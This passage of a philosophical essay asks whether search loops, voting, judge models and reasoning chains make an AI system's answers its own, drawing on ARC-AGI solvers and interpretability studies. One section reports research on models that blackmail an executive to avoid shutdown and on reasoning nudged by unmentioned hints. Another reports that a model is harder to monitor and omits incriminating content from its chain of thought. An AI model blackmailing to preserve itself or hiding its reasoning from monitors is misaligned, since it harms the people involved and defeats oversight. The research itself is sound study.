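They think extra code helps but does not solve the problem. A memory store, for instance, only adds text to the prompt. If two systems use the same network and partly shared memory stores, it is unclear whether there are two agents or two views of one.

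The bakery example partly supports this. One network served both the Monday scorer and the Tuesday scorer, so it is hard to say which choice was the network's. However, a loop can be much more consistent than the network it calls. A vote over hundreds of chains gives the answer 18 far more reliably than a single chain does. If an agent must answer the same question the same way each time, the network with its loop is a better candidate than the network alone.

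Perrier and Bennett could reply that this steadiness is fragile, and they would have a point, because a lower sampling temperature was enough to move the vote to 26. They think a person has an underlying unity, anchored in a body and a mind, that persists however anyone describes them. A company has no body, and they say it gets its identity from stable legal practices. A commercial loop might get some identity in a similar way if its owner kept its code fixed and answered for its results, though the stability would come from the owner.

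Their paper argues a position and reports no experiments. Its standard of unity is also stricter than the bakery problem requires. An agent that makes plans for next year has to last until then, but calculating the revenue from 16 loaves takes a few minutes. A system could stay unified for that long even if its identity would not survive an overnight change of scorer.

### Whose standard, and who starts?

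The table compares the common arrangements by what starts the selection, what supplies the standard and whether the network receives the result. The rows run from the choice that is least the network's own to the one that is most its own.

| Arrangement | What starts the selection? | Where does the standard come from? | Does the network get the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user picks among drafts | The user | The user | Only if the user continues from the chosen draft |
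| A test suite | The developer's code | Whoever wrote the tests | Not in plain best-of-n |
| A separate reward model | The developer's code | People's ratings, learned in training | Not in plain best-of-n |
| A bare count | The developer's code | The developer's rule, applied to the network's own answers | No |
| The network as judge | The developer's code | The network's weights and the developer's prompt | Usually not |
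| The network asks for more attempts and compares them | The network | Mainly the network's weights | Yes |

When the network supplies drafts and a user picks one, the choice is the user's, just as the choice among a designer's five book covers belongs to the editor who makes it. The user may well deliberate about which to pick.

A test suite can select a candidate without anyone looking at it, but somebody decided in advance what would count as a correct result. A reward model's standard is harder to trace, because training combines many raters' judgements and introduces errors, and the result may not match any one person's view.

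A bare count ranks higher because it adds no outside judgment about which answers are good. The developer sets the sampling temperature and decides that the most common answer wins. Given those choices, the network's own tendencies determine the result, so if they shift from favoring 18 to favoring 26, the result changes too. Yet a vote ignores the reasons in the chains, while a proof checker, which is low in the table, checks every one of them. An arrangement can therefore do well on ownership and badly on sensitivity to reasons, or the other way round.

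When the network judges the chains of reasoning, its choice depends partly on the developer's prompt. It may pick a different chain if the developer asks which solution a child could follow most easily, instead of which is correct. The judging is still the network's, just as a human examiner who applies a board's marking scheme still has to think about each script.

In the last arrangement, suppose the network writes one chain for the bakery problem and gets 26. It then writes that it may have missed a subtraction and requests five more attempts. Ordinary code runs them and puts all six chains into the prompt. The network compares them, finds that the first one left out the café's loaves, and answers 18. The scorer-swap test doesn't apply here because there is no outside scorer to replace. A developer still provided the tool, capped the number of attempts and trained the network, but a person's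 abilities and habits of thought also come partly from other people.

Having a standard as a part is a weak kind of ownership, so one objection to this ranking has limited force. The objection is that if the agent is the network and the loop together, the scorer is inside the agent in every row except the first, and the standard is already the agent's own. A carpenter didn't invent her spirit level, but she can notice that it gives odd readings and stop trusting it. The usual loops with a test suite, a reward model or a count can't do this. If the brevity scorer keeps returning 26, no part of the loop will check whether that score is right. A network that receives its tools' results could at least disregard one that looked wrong.

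### A solver with three companies' models

Real systems often combine several of these arrangements. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

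Land's loop independently generates up to 29 candidates per puzzle. Of these, 21 come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 Preview and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs get the puzzle as text, some get it as a picture, and others write a program to solve it. The loop stops early if the first few candidates agree strongly.

The code then pastes every candidate's reasoning and grid into one long prompt and sends it to GPT-5.2 three times in parallel. Each time, GPT-5.2 judges the candidates and picks a first and a second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. The two grids with the most points become the solver's guesses.

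The solver scored 72.9% on puzzles that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, keeps private. When the foundation announced the result in February 2026, it was the highest score on its verified leaderboard, where the best single model listed, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2%. Land warns that newer models had already narrowed the gap, so how the solver reaches its answers now matters more than its score.

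The judges compare the content of candidates more thoroughly than most scorers do. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one candidate was right. A vote would have used both guesses on wrong grids. A judge wrote that most candidates had found the main rule, but that the examples didn't settle what happens at the edge of the grid. It chose two grids to cover both possibilities, and the solver got the puzzle right.

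At least one candidate was right on 144 of the public puzzles' 167 test grids, and the solver got 128 right. Excluding answers the judges wrote themselves, the judges got seven more right than a vote would have. Land worked this out afterwards from a single run, on puzzles he had also used to tune the system, so the figure is rough.

He credits the gain to the judges' access to the full reasoning. That is plausible, but he says he hasn't tested judges that see only the grids, so we don't know how much the reasoning affected the choice. On 17 grids, the solver returned wrong answers even though a correct candidate was available. In one of these cases, the judge noted that most of the 29 candidates had converged on the same answer and set aside the "outliers", which included the correct ones. Judges can evidently resort to something close to counting how many candidates agree.

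Claude Opus 4.5 writes at most one candidate per puzzle, and the solver sends nothing back to it. According to Land, it was the only model to solve several tasks from text. When the solver returns one of those answers, Anthropic's model wrote it, OpenAI's model selected it and Land's code submitted it. In most of the code runs, however, the model can test its program, look at the output and revise the program before submitting a grid, so there is more self-directed checking in producing one of these candidates than in the loop that collects them.

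Land deliberated about the design, but he can't have chosen the answers to the hidden puzzles, which he never saw. He still has considerable influence on the standard the judges apply. Their prompt includes a warning that the final grid often introduces something new that many solutions fail to allow for. This warning comes from his knowledge of the benchmark and could push a judge towards an unusual candidate.

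The judge runs are the best candidates for deliberators. Each one aims at an answer, sees the rival arguments and writes out a comparison. The standard it applies is partly its own, because GPT-5.2's weights determine how it follows Land's instructions. But the final decision is made by a points rule, which gives two points to a judge's first choice and one to its second. Suppose the three judges choose X and Y, Z and W, and X and V, in that order of preference. Grid X gets four points, Z gets two and the others get one each, so the solver guesses X and Z, a pair that no judge proposed. If the second judge chose Z and W together to cover two readings of the puzzle, the points rule defeats that plan. This hardly matters when all three judges agree, but Land says that they often disagree on the harder puzzles.

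The solver also allows a judge to write a new grid. Judges did this 17 times across the public run and solved one extra grid, for which none of the 29 candidates was right. In that case, the judge combined the room layout, the meaning of some arrows and the recolouring rule from different candidates. This is close to the third step of Dennett's model, in which a person reasons from the considerations that have survived. The solver still had to select the new grid using its points rule, but the judge had worked out that grid from other models' reasoning.

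### Whose name goes on the score

The author column of the leaderboard that Land reproduces lists Johan Land for his solver and OpenAI for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 wrote most of the solver's candidates and did all its judging, but the column credits whoever assembled the system. This is a reasonable way to award a score, though it doesn't show which part of the system did the thinking.

Assigning credit became more awkward with ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the benchmark, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. It lists both under the model's name and names the harness used for each, the code that connects the model to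 the game.

The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher one, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes them in the same terms. Neither description mentions generating competing attempts or using a scorer to choose among them. The harnesses differ in how they manage the model's context, so the 37-point gap is not evidence about search.

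Extra reasoning doesn't explain the difference either. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 62.7% run used the model's maximum reasoning effort and the 99.9% run used a lower setting. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model solved all six levels of a game when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

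These results give some support to Perrier and Bennett's complaint that a network keeps nothing between calls, since preserving its reasoning made such a large difference. They also show that outside code can matter a great deal without taking over the choice. The Standard harness is closer to Otto's notebook than Digital Andy's database is, because the model decides what to write down and later gets it back. The adapter returns the model's own earlier reasoning to it. In both cases, the model still makes the next move. In Land's solver, by contrast, code chooses two of 29 finished answers by adding up points.

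## Does the surviving chain give the reason for the answer?

When Land's solver picks two grids by adding up points, the reasoning behind those grids can't include the points, because the models wrote it before the code did the sum. The chains in the bakery loop can't include their scores either. On Tuesday, with the brevity scorer, the loop returns chain D: 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26. A user could ask why this chain reached 26, and also why the loop returned it.

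The working partly explains the 26, since it leaves out the café's loaves, but it doesn't explain why the loop returned this chain. Monday's batch very probably contained the same chain D, word for word, and Monday's loop discarded it. Text that was identical on both days can't explain why the loop kept it on only one of them. The scorer and the other seven chains explain the difference, and the network had access to neither when it wrote chain D.

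A chain can still be selected partly because of its qualities. A proof checker passes a proof because every step follows, so someone who knows about the checker can see from the proof why it passed. But if four other proofs also passed, they couldn't see from this one why the loop returned it instead of the others.

Tree search makes the two questions harder to separate, because the scores affect what the network writes next. Yet the finished solution in the Game of 24 example shows only the steps that led to 24, not the lines of reasoning that the loop dropped.

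### One answer, two incompatible arguments

Suppose a necklace disappeared from a hall at exactly nine. A guest had left through the hall, alone, when the clock there showed nine. Could she have taken it? A loop samples three chains:

| | What the chain concludes about the clock | Where that puts the guest at nine | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | It was fast | Already on her way home | No |
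| Chain 2 | It was slow | Still at dinner with six other people | No |
| Chain 3 | It was right | Alone in the hall | Yes |

The vote returns "No" by two to one. But the clock can't have been both fast and slow, so at least one of the arguments for "No" is wrong.

Neither chain's argument seems to be the agent's reason for giving the returned answer, because the loop chose that answer only by counting the runs' answers. Each run may have had its own reason for "No", but the loop could show the user either chain without changing the answer. Crediting the agent with both arguments would give it contradictory beliefs about the clock. "The clock was wrong one way or the other" would fit both, but no chain argued for that, and nothing in the loop combined the two arguments.

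Wang and colleagues compare the vote to how people grow more confident when different ways of thinking lead to the same answer. The comparison works when the chains can all be sound, as with chains A, B and C in the bakery problem. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case, a physics question about the probability of a measurement. Four chains used an inner product and four used a ratio of squared lengths, and both methods gave 1/3, so each is a check on the other. The two chains about the clock don't check each other, because one of them must have reached "No" through a mistake.

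Different arguments for the same answer seem to be common. Parulekar and colleagues sampled 12 chains per question from four small open models, on 1,619 questions in law, science, medicine, logic and story interpretation. They had another model split each chain into steps, and they merged the steps that made the same claim. They then compared the best-supported argument for the chosen answer with a randomly chosen argument for the same answer. The two shared a median of 29% of their steps. Different arguments can be compatible, but a vote count doesn't show whether they are.

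### What the discarded chains do

In a vote, every chain affects the count, whether or not the user sees it. If the answer 18 beats the answer 26 by four votes to three, deleting one of the chains that reached 18 produces a tie.

In best-of-n, the discarded chains determine the score a chain needs to win. If one of them had scored as well as the solution that reached 601 on the competition problem, Zhao and colleagues' loop would have compared the two and might have returned the other. But if we delete all 199 losing solutions, the loop still returns 601. The losing solutions explain why that solution ranked first of 200, but they played no part in how it reached 601. In rejection sampling, the discarded chains don't even affect the score a chain needs, because the developer fixes the pass mark in advance.

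The discarded chains add no content to the returned chain when the model samples each one independently, which *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025) describes as the typical arrangement. Even if a discarded chain contained a decisive objection to the returned one, the returned text would be the same.

Vote counts can still help a user judge how far to trust the answer. When all 12 chains agreed in Parulekar and colleagues' study, the vote was right 87.4% of the time. It was right 49.6% of the time when the leading answer was ahead by less than a quarter of the votes, and 40.9% of the time when a tie was broken at random. A user who gets only the winning chain can't tell which of these cases applies, and a chain from a narrow win may be just as fluent as one from a unanimous vote.

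### Which sentences make a difference

Even working out how a chain reached its answer is harder than the written steps suggest, because a sentence can appear in the chain without affecting the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a single chain is not enough to measure a sentence's effect. They cut the chain at that sentence, have the network write the rest again many times, and compare the answers the new versions reach.

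In the bakery example, the network's chance of reaching 18 is 0.40 before it writes anything, about 0.33 after "16 − 3 = 13", and 1 after "13 − 4 = 9". Chain A's first line is correct and necessary to the argument, but writing it made the right answer slightly less likely, and the whole increase came from the second line.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a well-known test scenario. A model acting as an email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times at each sentence. An idea often reappears after researchers remove it, so the team also kept resampling until it no longer reappeared, and measured the outcome only in those chains.

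Removing statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" from such a chain shifted the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, although a reader would probably take such a statement as the reason for the blackmail. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation matters, since their method tests the text and not the network's internal states.

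A chain can also leave out something that affected it. In another experiment, the researchers gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common, and for each one picked a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put progressively more of the chain, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

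The more of the chain Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint's influence was spread over many small choices, such as which fact to bring up and whether to go back over a step, rather than confined to a single sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with the hint than without it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and consider it real but biased reasoning, not a cover story. They had selected questions on which the hint worked, and note that such hints usually fail to change a model's answer.

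Researchers found a similar effect when they asked a model whether to interview a job applicant and changed only the name on the résumé. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such chains. Yet differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for an estimated 77.5%, on average, of the gap in its judgments between a stereotypically Black woman's name and a stereotypically White man's. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Each consideration in a chain may be true and relevant even though the name helped determine which ones the model included.

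Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would object to calling any of this reasoning, because he thinks such text reflects statistical regularities in the training data. Resampling can show which parts of the text change the answer, but it doesn't settle whether the text should be called reasoning.

### When the answer comes before the argument

Sometimes the network's internal state already indicates the answer before the written argument gets there. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped chains at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

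1. A probe, which is a small trained classifier, predicted it from the network's internal activations.
2. The researchers cut the chain short and made the model answer at once.
3. A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and reported which answer it pointed to, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the text lags behind what the network already represents. To measure the lag, the researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. A difference near zero means that they improved at about the same rate.

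| | Broad knowledge questions (MMLU) | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning tracked its internal state almost exactly. On easier questions, which mostly need recall, much of the reasoning came after the answer could already be read from that state. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the chain began. The chain still opened with a remark about needing to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. GPT-OSS-120B shows the same difference between easy and hard questions, but less sharply.

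Reading an answer from a network's activations doesn't prove that the answer is already fixed, but the forced answers and early stopping gave similar results. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's chains on the easier questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the omitted text had evidently made little difference to the answer.

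Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden insight were about half as common per step in chains where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045). These moments therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty rather than being for show, although Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether they came before or after the internal change.

These results complicate selection by a judge model, which grades the written argument. On an easy question, the judge could prefer a chain for an argument that had little to do with how the network reached its answer. The argument would then help explain why the loop returned that chain, but it would explain little about why the network gave that answer.

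### People leave out alternatives too

A woman who says she took a flat because it is near the station has explained her choice, even if she doesn't mention the six others she saw. Similarly, a surviving chain may give the reason for the answer even if it doesn't mention the discarded chains.

The reply is right that an explanation needn't list every rejected option. But it works only if what she likes about the flat is also why she chose it over the others. In a loop, the reasons supporting an answer can differ from the reason it was selected. The working in chain D supports 26, but the loop returned that chain because it had only two steps. Similarly, a tenant might praise the short walk to the station when a housing office had assigned her the flat because its address came first in the alphabet.

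She can also usually say why she turned down the cheaper flat, because she saw both. The run that wrote chain D had no access to chain A. A developer could paste both chains into a new prompt and ask the network why D is better, but the answer would be a new comparison, not a report of what the brevity scorer did.

People can be wrong about why they chose something. Their stated reason, like the chain, may then be a good argument for the option without being the reason it was chosen. The fact that some human explanations have this problem doesn't make the chain a better explanation. The reply works best for a loop like Land's, in which a judge writes out a comparison before it chooses. That comparison may well contain reasons that affected the choice, but a user who sees only the winning chain doesn't see them. The comparison is also a written chain, and could be as incomplete as any other.

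### What a full explanation would record

Parulekar and colleagues merge their 12 chains into a graph that is a partial record of this kind. A step's weight is the share of chains that state it, multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises. If eight of the 12 chains state a step and those premises average 0.5, the step's weight is 0.33. The system returns the answer with the greatest weight and keeps the best line of argument for each losing answer. This record is the system's main benefit, since its answers were right 69.4% of the time, against 69.0% for a plain vote.

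One tax question involved a statute that covers a child of the taxpayer's brother or sister, and asked whether Alice has that relationship to Bob. Eight chains wrongly answered no and four correctly answered yes. In the graph, the split comes from one step. The majority's version treats Alice as the taxpayer and Bob as her uncle, while the minority's treats Alice as the daughter of Bob's brother. Only three chains state the majority's version outright, and four state the minority's. The system still returned the wrong answer, but a reader of the record could find the mistake by checking the majority's step against the statute.

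Merging has a cost, because the resulting line may be an argument that no single chain made. On a question about a newborn with a defect in the abdominal wall, the merged line called the defect an omphalocele in one step and drew its conclusion for gastroschisis, a different condition. Six chains had stated the mistaken step, so the count made it look reliable. A full record would therefore keep the original chains as well. For Tuesday's answer to the bakery problem, it might look like this:

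| What to record | Tuesday's entry |
|---|---|
| The network, prompt and sampling settings | The same network and prompt as on Monday, at temperature 1 |
| Every candidate, including any that the loop dropped unfinished | Three copies of chain D, one each of A, B and C, and two with other mistakes |
| The scorer, each score and any comments from a judge | Fewer steps score higher; chain D has two and the rest have at least three |
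| The selection rule, including how it breaks ties and when it stops | Return the highest score after eight chains |
| What each step did to the chance of the answer | "16 − 3 = 13" raised the chance of 26 from 0.30 to 0.67, and going straight to the price made it certain |

The information in the first four rows explains why the loop returned chain D. Keeping it takes almost no extra work, because the loop already has it when it chooses. The last row explains how the chain reached 26, but filling it in requires many new runs. At the 100 runs per sentence that Macar and colleagues used, a chain of 50 sentences would need 5,000 runs to explain an answer that the loop had picked from eight chains.

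## Does it matter if the search runs inside one chain instead?

Those eight chains came from eight separate runs, but a reasoning model can make several attempts in a single run. For the bakery problem it might write: "16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26. Wait, the café keeps 4 of those. 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18." The first attempt repeats chain D, and the rest corrects it. No outside scorer rejected the first attempt, and the only code involved is the few lines that pick each token.

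### Trying again in the same text

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides R1's chains into four phases. The model defines the problem, works through it to a first answer (the "bloom"), goes back over that work one or more times ("reconstruction") and then gives its final answer.

When a chain backtracks, the failed attempt and the objection to it stay in the text, so each later token can draw on both. The independent samples in a loop such as best-of-n can't draw on each other, which is the main difference between such a loop and a single chain.

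In the bakery example, after an independent sample has given 26, the next one still reaches 18 with probability 0.40. Suppose instead that the network always recognises a wrong answer, never repeats one it has rejected, and otherwise keeps the same odds. Once it has ruled out 26, its chance of reaching 18 next is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. The whole search takes about 2.1 attempts on average instead of 2.5. This modest reduction comes only from not repeating answers. As in a critique loop, the larger benefit comes from the line about the café.

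A failed attempt can also lead the network to a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues suspected that a long stretch of faulty reasoning makes a wrong solution look more probable, and in a single chain that stretch stays in the network's context. R1's correct chains tend to be shorter than its incorrect ones, though this may be because hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, it is still unclear how R1 chooses an answer when its attempts contradict each other.

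Much of the evaluation a model does while reasoning is hidden from the user. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts reasoning steps with a scheme from education that separates remembering and applying from analysing and evaluating. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the models' internal reasoning but only 5.4% in the solutions they presented. A user who sees only the solution is in much the same position as one who sees only the winner of a best-of-n batch.

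### Several voices in one chain

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models do well partly because their chains resemble a conversation. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write chains for 8,262 problems, and compared each with an ordinary model from the same family. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four features in every chain: a question followed by its answer, a shift of perspective, a conflict between perspectives and a reconciliation.

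Longer chains have more room for all of these, so the researchers adjusted for length and compared chains on the same problem. R1's chains were still 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to contain repeated questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain repeated shifts of perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points. The researchers list a significant increase in open conflict only for QwQ-32B, at 29 points.

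In one task, R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". It rejected one wording for adding an idea that was not in the original, noted that "cast" can be weaker than "flung", and settled on "hurled". Within this single chain, R1 compared candidates by their content and gave a reason for each rejection, which best-of-n does not do when it scores each chain separately.

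Gemini also identified the perspectives, or voices, in each chain. It counted them, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each, described each one's expertise and assigned every stretch of text to one of them. It found seven voices in the rewriting example, including one that proposed wordings and one that tried to preserve the original meaning.

To test this method, the researchers gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimate of the number of speakers correlated with the true number at 0.86. It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. The test shows that Gemini can separate voices that exist, but it can't confirm that R1's chain had seven, because a chain may not have a true number of voices.

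*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent commentary, accepts that the count measures something real but finds too little evidence of distinct entities with personalities, and notes that the personality scores were checked less rigorously than the other measures. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether a chain is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

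Another limit of using a model to label chains is that models may share labeling tendencies that people lack. On the four conversational features, Gemini's labels agreed more closely with those of another model, GPT-5.2 (an average score of 0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement), than with a human rater's (0.725).

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three small models labeled each sentence, and the majority label was used. The models agreed well overall, but their disagreements were concentrated on whether a sentence that admits a mistake is a correction or a change of strategy. This distinction matters for any comparison with search, because a correction repairs the current candidate, while a change of strategy moves to another. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which studies bursts of backtracking in 6,000 chains, used the same model to write the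 chains and label their parts, so the model could miss the same things in labeling that it missed in writing.

### Turning up the conversation

Counting features can't show that they help, so Kim and colleagues also intervened in a network while it wrote. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, not R1 itself. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits such a network's internal activations into thousands of features, each of which is a direction in which the activations can vary. The researchers picked a feature that responds to words like "Oh!", which mark surprise or realisation in conversation. At every token, their code added the feature's direction d, multiplied by a strength s, to the activation h:

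h′ = h + s·d

The task was Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. For example, one problem is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 problems was 27.1% without the intervention, 54.8% at a strength of 10 and 23.8% at −10. At a strength of 10, all four conversational features, backtracking, and checking a result against the target also became more common.

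Doubling the accuracy is a large effect, but the researchers had chosen this feature because it looked promising. When they boosted features at random, conversational ones did only about four points better than the others. As *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out, the intervention can't rule out an unknown process that separately produces both the conversation and the better reasoning. "Oh!" is also a natural way to begin a correction, so the feature may help mainly by making the network check its work. In the study's statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for less than a quarter of the effect, but the model relies on Gemini's counts of them.

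For a second line of evidence, the researchers trained a small Qwen model, rewarding it for correct Countdown answers and, to a lesser extent, for correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common, although the researchers did not reward them directly, but reconciliation hardly increased. Kim and colleagues take this to suggest that the approaches in a chain compete instead of combining, making the process look more like a search than a discussion.

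### Branches that the network opens itself

A single chain is slow because each attempt has to wait for the one before it. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model to split its reasoning into parallel threads and merge them again, without anyone designing the branching by hand. The model first learns from examples how to run threads, and reinforcement learning then improves how it uses them.

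*ThreadWeaver* (2025) follows the same approach, in which the network can take two actions besides writing ordinary tokens. "Spawn" opens child threads, and "join" ends them and returns their results to the parent thread, in full or as a summary. In the bakery problem, the network might open two threads, get 26 from one and 18 from the other, and continue writing with both results in its context.

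Threads can't read one another between the spawn and the join, so the two attempts are as isolated as two samples in best-of-n, although both belong to one run of the model. Unlike in best-of-n, the network opened the threads itself and gets the results back. What it can do with them depends on how much the join returns. If the parent gets both threads in full, it can find the missing subtraction, but if it gets only "26" and "18", it has less information than the judges in Land's solver had.

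### When the weights absorb a search

A developer can also run a search first and train a network on the chains that survive it, as Kim and colleagues did in part of their study. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write 3,600 dialogues in which two to four characters work on Countdown problems together. They sampled 600 that ended in a correct solution and trained a small model on 500 of them. They trained a second copy of the small model on correct solutions to the same problems, written in a single voice, and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

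After 40 steps, the Qwen copy trained on dialogues solved about 38% of problems and the other Qwen copy solved about 28%. With a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The two Qwen copies performed almost equally well by the end, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

Picking the 600 dialogues was a form of rejection sampling, but the trained model writes a similar dialogue in a single run, with no test at the end. In the bakery problem, suppose a developer trains the network on chains that pass the test for 18, and the training works perfectly. The network then writes chains A, B and C with probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the same as under rejection sampling. Users could not tell the two systems apart by their answers, but rejection sampling draws 2.5 chains on average and discards the failures, while the trained network writes only one.

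If deliberation requires rejecting some candidates while the question is open, the trained network doesn't deliberate about the loaves, because it has learned the result of a search. However, training on surviving chains can also teach a network to search. A dialogue that reaches the right answer may include wrong turns and corrections, as an example in the study does ("Wait, let me recalculate..."). A network trained on such dialogues may write and reject attempts at new problems.

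### Recurrent depth

The search could also happen without written steps. An ordinary network passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and the result of a late layer can reach an early one only through a written token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model that instead repeats a block of layers before it outputs the next token. In an example from *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer network runs layers 2 and 3 three times, so each token goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, as many steps as in an eight-layer network.

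In principle, extra depth can replace some written search. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can determine whether a path of links connects two points in a graph. No network of fixed depth can do this if standard conjectures in complexity theory are true.

Recurrent depth became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in GPT-6 Astra and warned that the model would reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). According to Kahn (2026), in *Why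 are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, OpenAI staff said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, does not mention recurrent depth, but it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The repeated layers may not be the reason, since Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitoring to causes unrelated to architecture.

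*recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports an informal test of several OpenAI models with their written reasoning suppressed. The task level at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can evidently do more without writing, but this isn't evidence of a hidden search, because a network can get better at producing an answer without producing and rejecting alternatives. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that repeated layers don't by themselves suppress a written chain. A model that uses them may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model.

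Another looped model, GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs a block of 28 layers twice but still does a lot of its checking in writing. kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* reports that the model is prone to overlong rounds of reasoning and self-checking.

### From the same search to the same status

Suppose we accept that a reasoning model deliberates when it writes 26, objects that the café's loaves are missing, and corrects the answer to 18. There is then an argument for extending this to outer loops:

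1. The search inside the chain is deliberation.
2. An outer loop can carry out the same search, with the same attempts, objections and corrections in the same order, each influencing the next in the same way.
3. Whether the attempts occur in one run or in several calls makes no difference to which reasons the process considers or how they affect the answer.
4. The outer loop's search is therefore deliberation too.

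The third step has more support than it may seem. Outside code already runs the network again for every token, so a program could stop the bakery chain after "26", save the text and send it back to the network the next day. Apart from rounding errors, the network would give the same probabilities for the next token as it would have without the pause. It would be odd if the overnight pause stopped the chain from being deliberation.

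However, a loop that only saves text and sends it back doesn't select anything. The second step is false of best-of-n, because independent samples don't influence each other, so the argument can't show that best-of-n has the same status as a long chain. A critic can also use the argument in reverse, since someone who accepts the second and third steps but is sure that no outer loop deliberates should conclude that the chain doesn't deliberate either.

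For other loops, we have to check whether they differ from a chain in a way that matters. The most plausible differences are whether the model has access to rejected attempts, what controls when the search stops, and where the standard comes from.

| Arrangement | Where the attempts occur | Can a later attempt draw on an earlier failure? | What ends the search? | Where does the standard come from? |
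|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Separate runs | No | The number of samples, which a developer sets | The scorer |
| Critique and rewrite | Separate calls | Yes | The critic's approval or a limit | Often the same weights, with a developer's prompt |
| One long chain | One run | Yes | The network or a limit | The network's weights |
| Learned branches | One run, in separate threads | Only after the join | The network or a limit | The network's weights |

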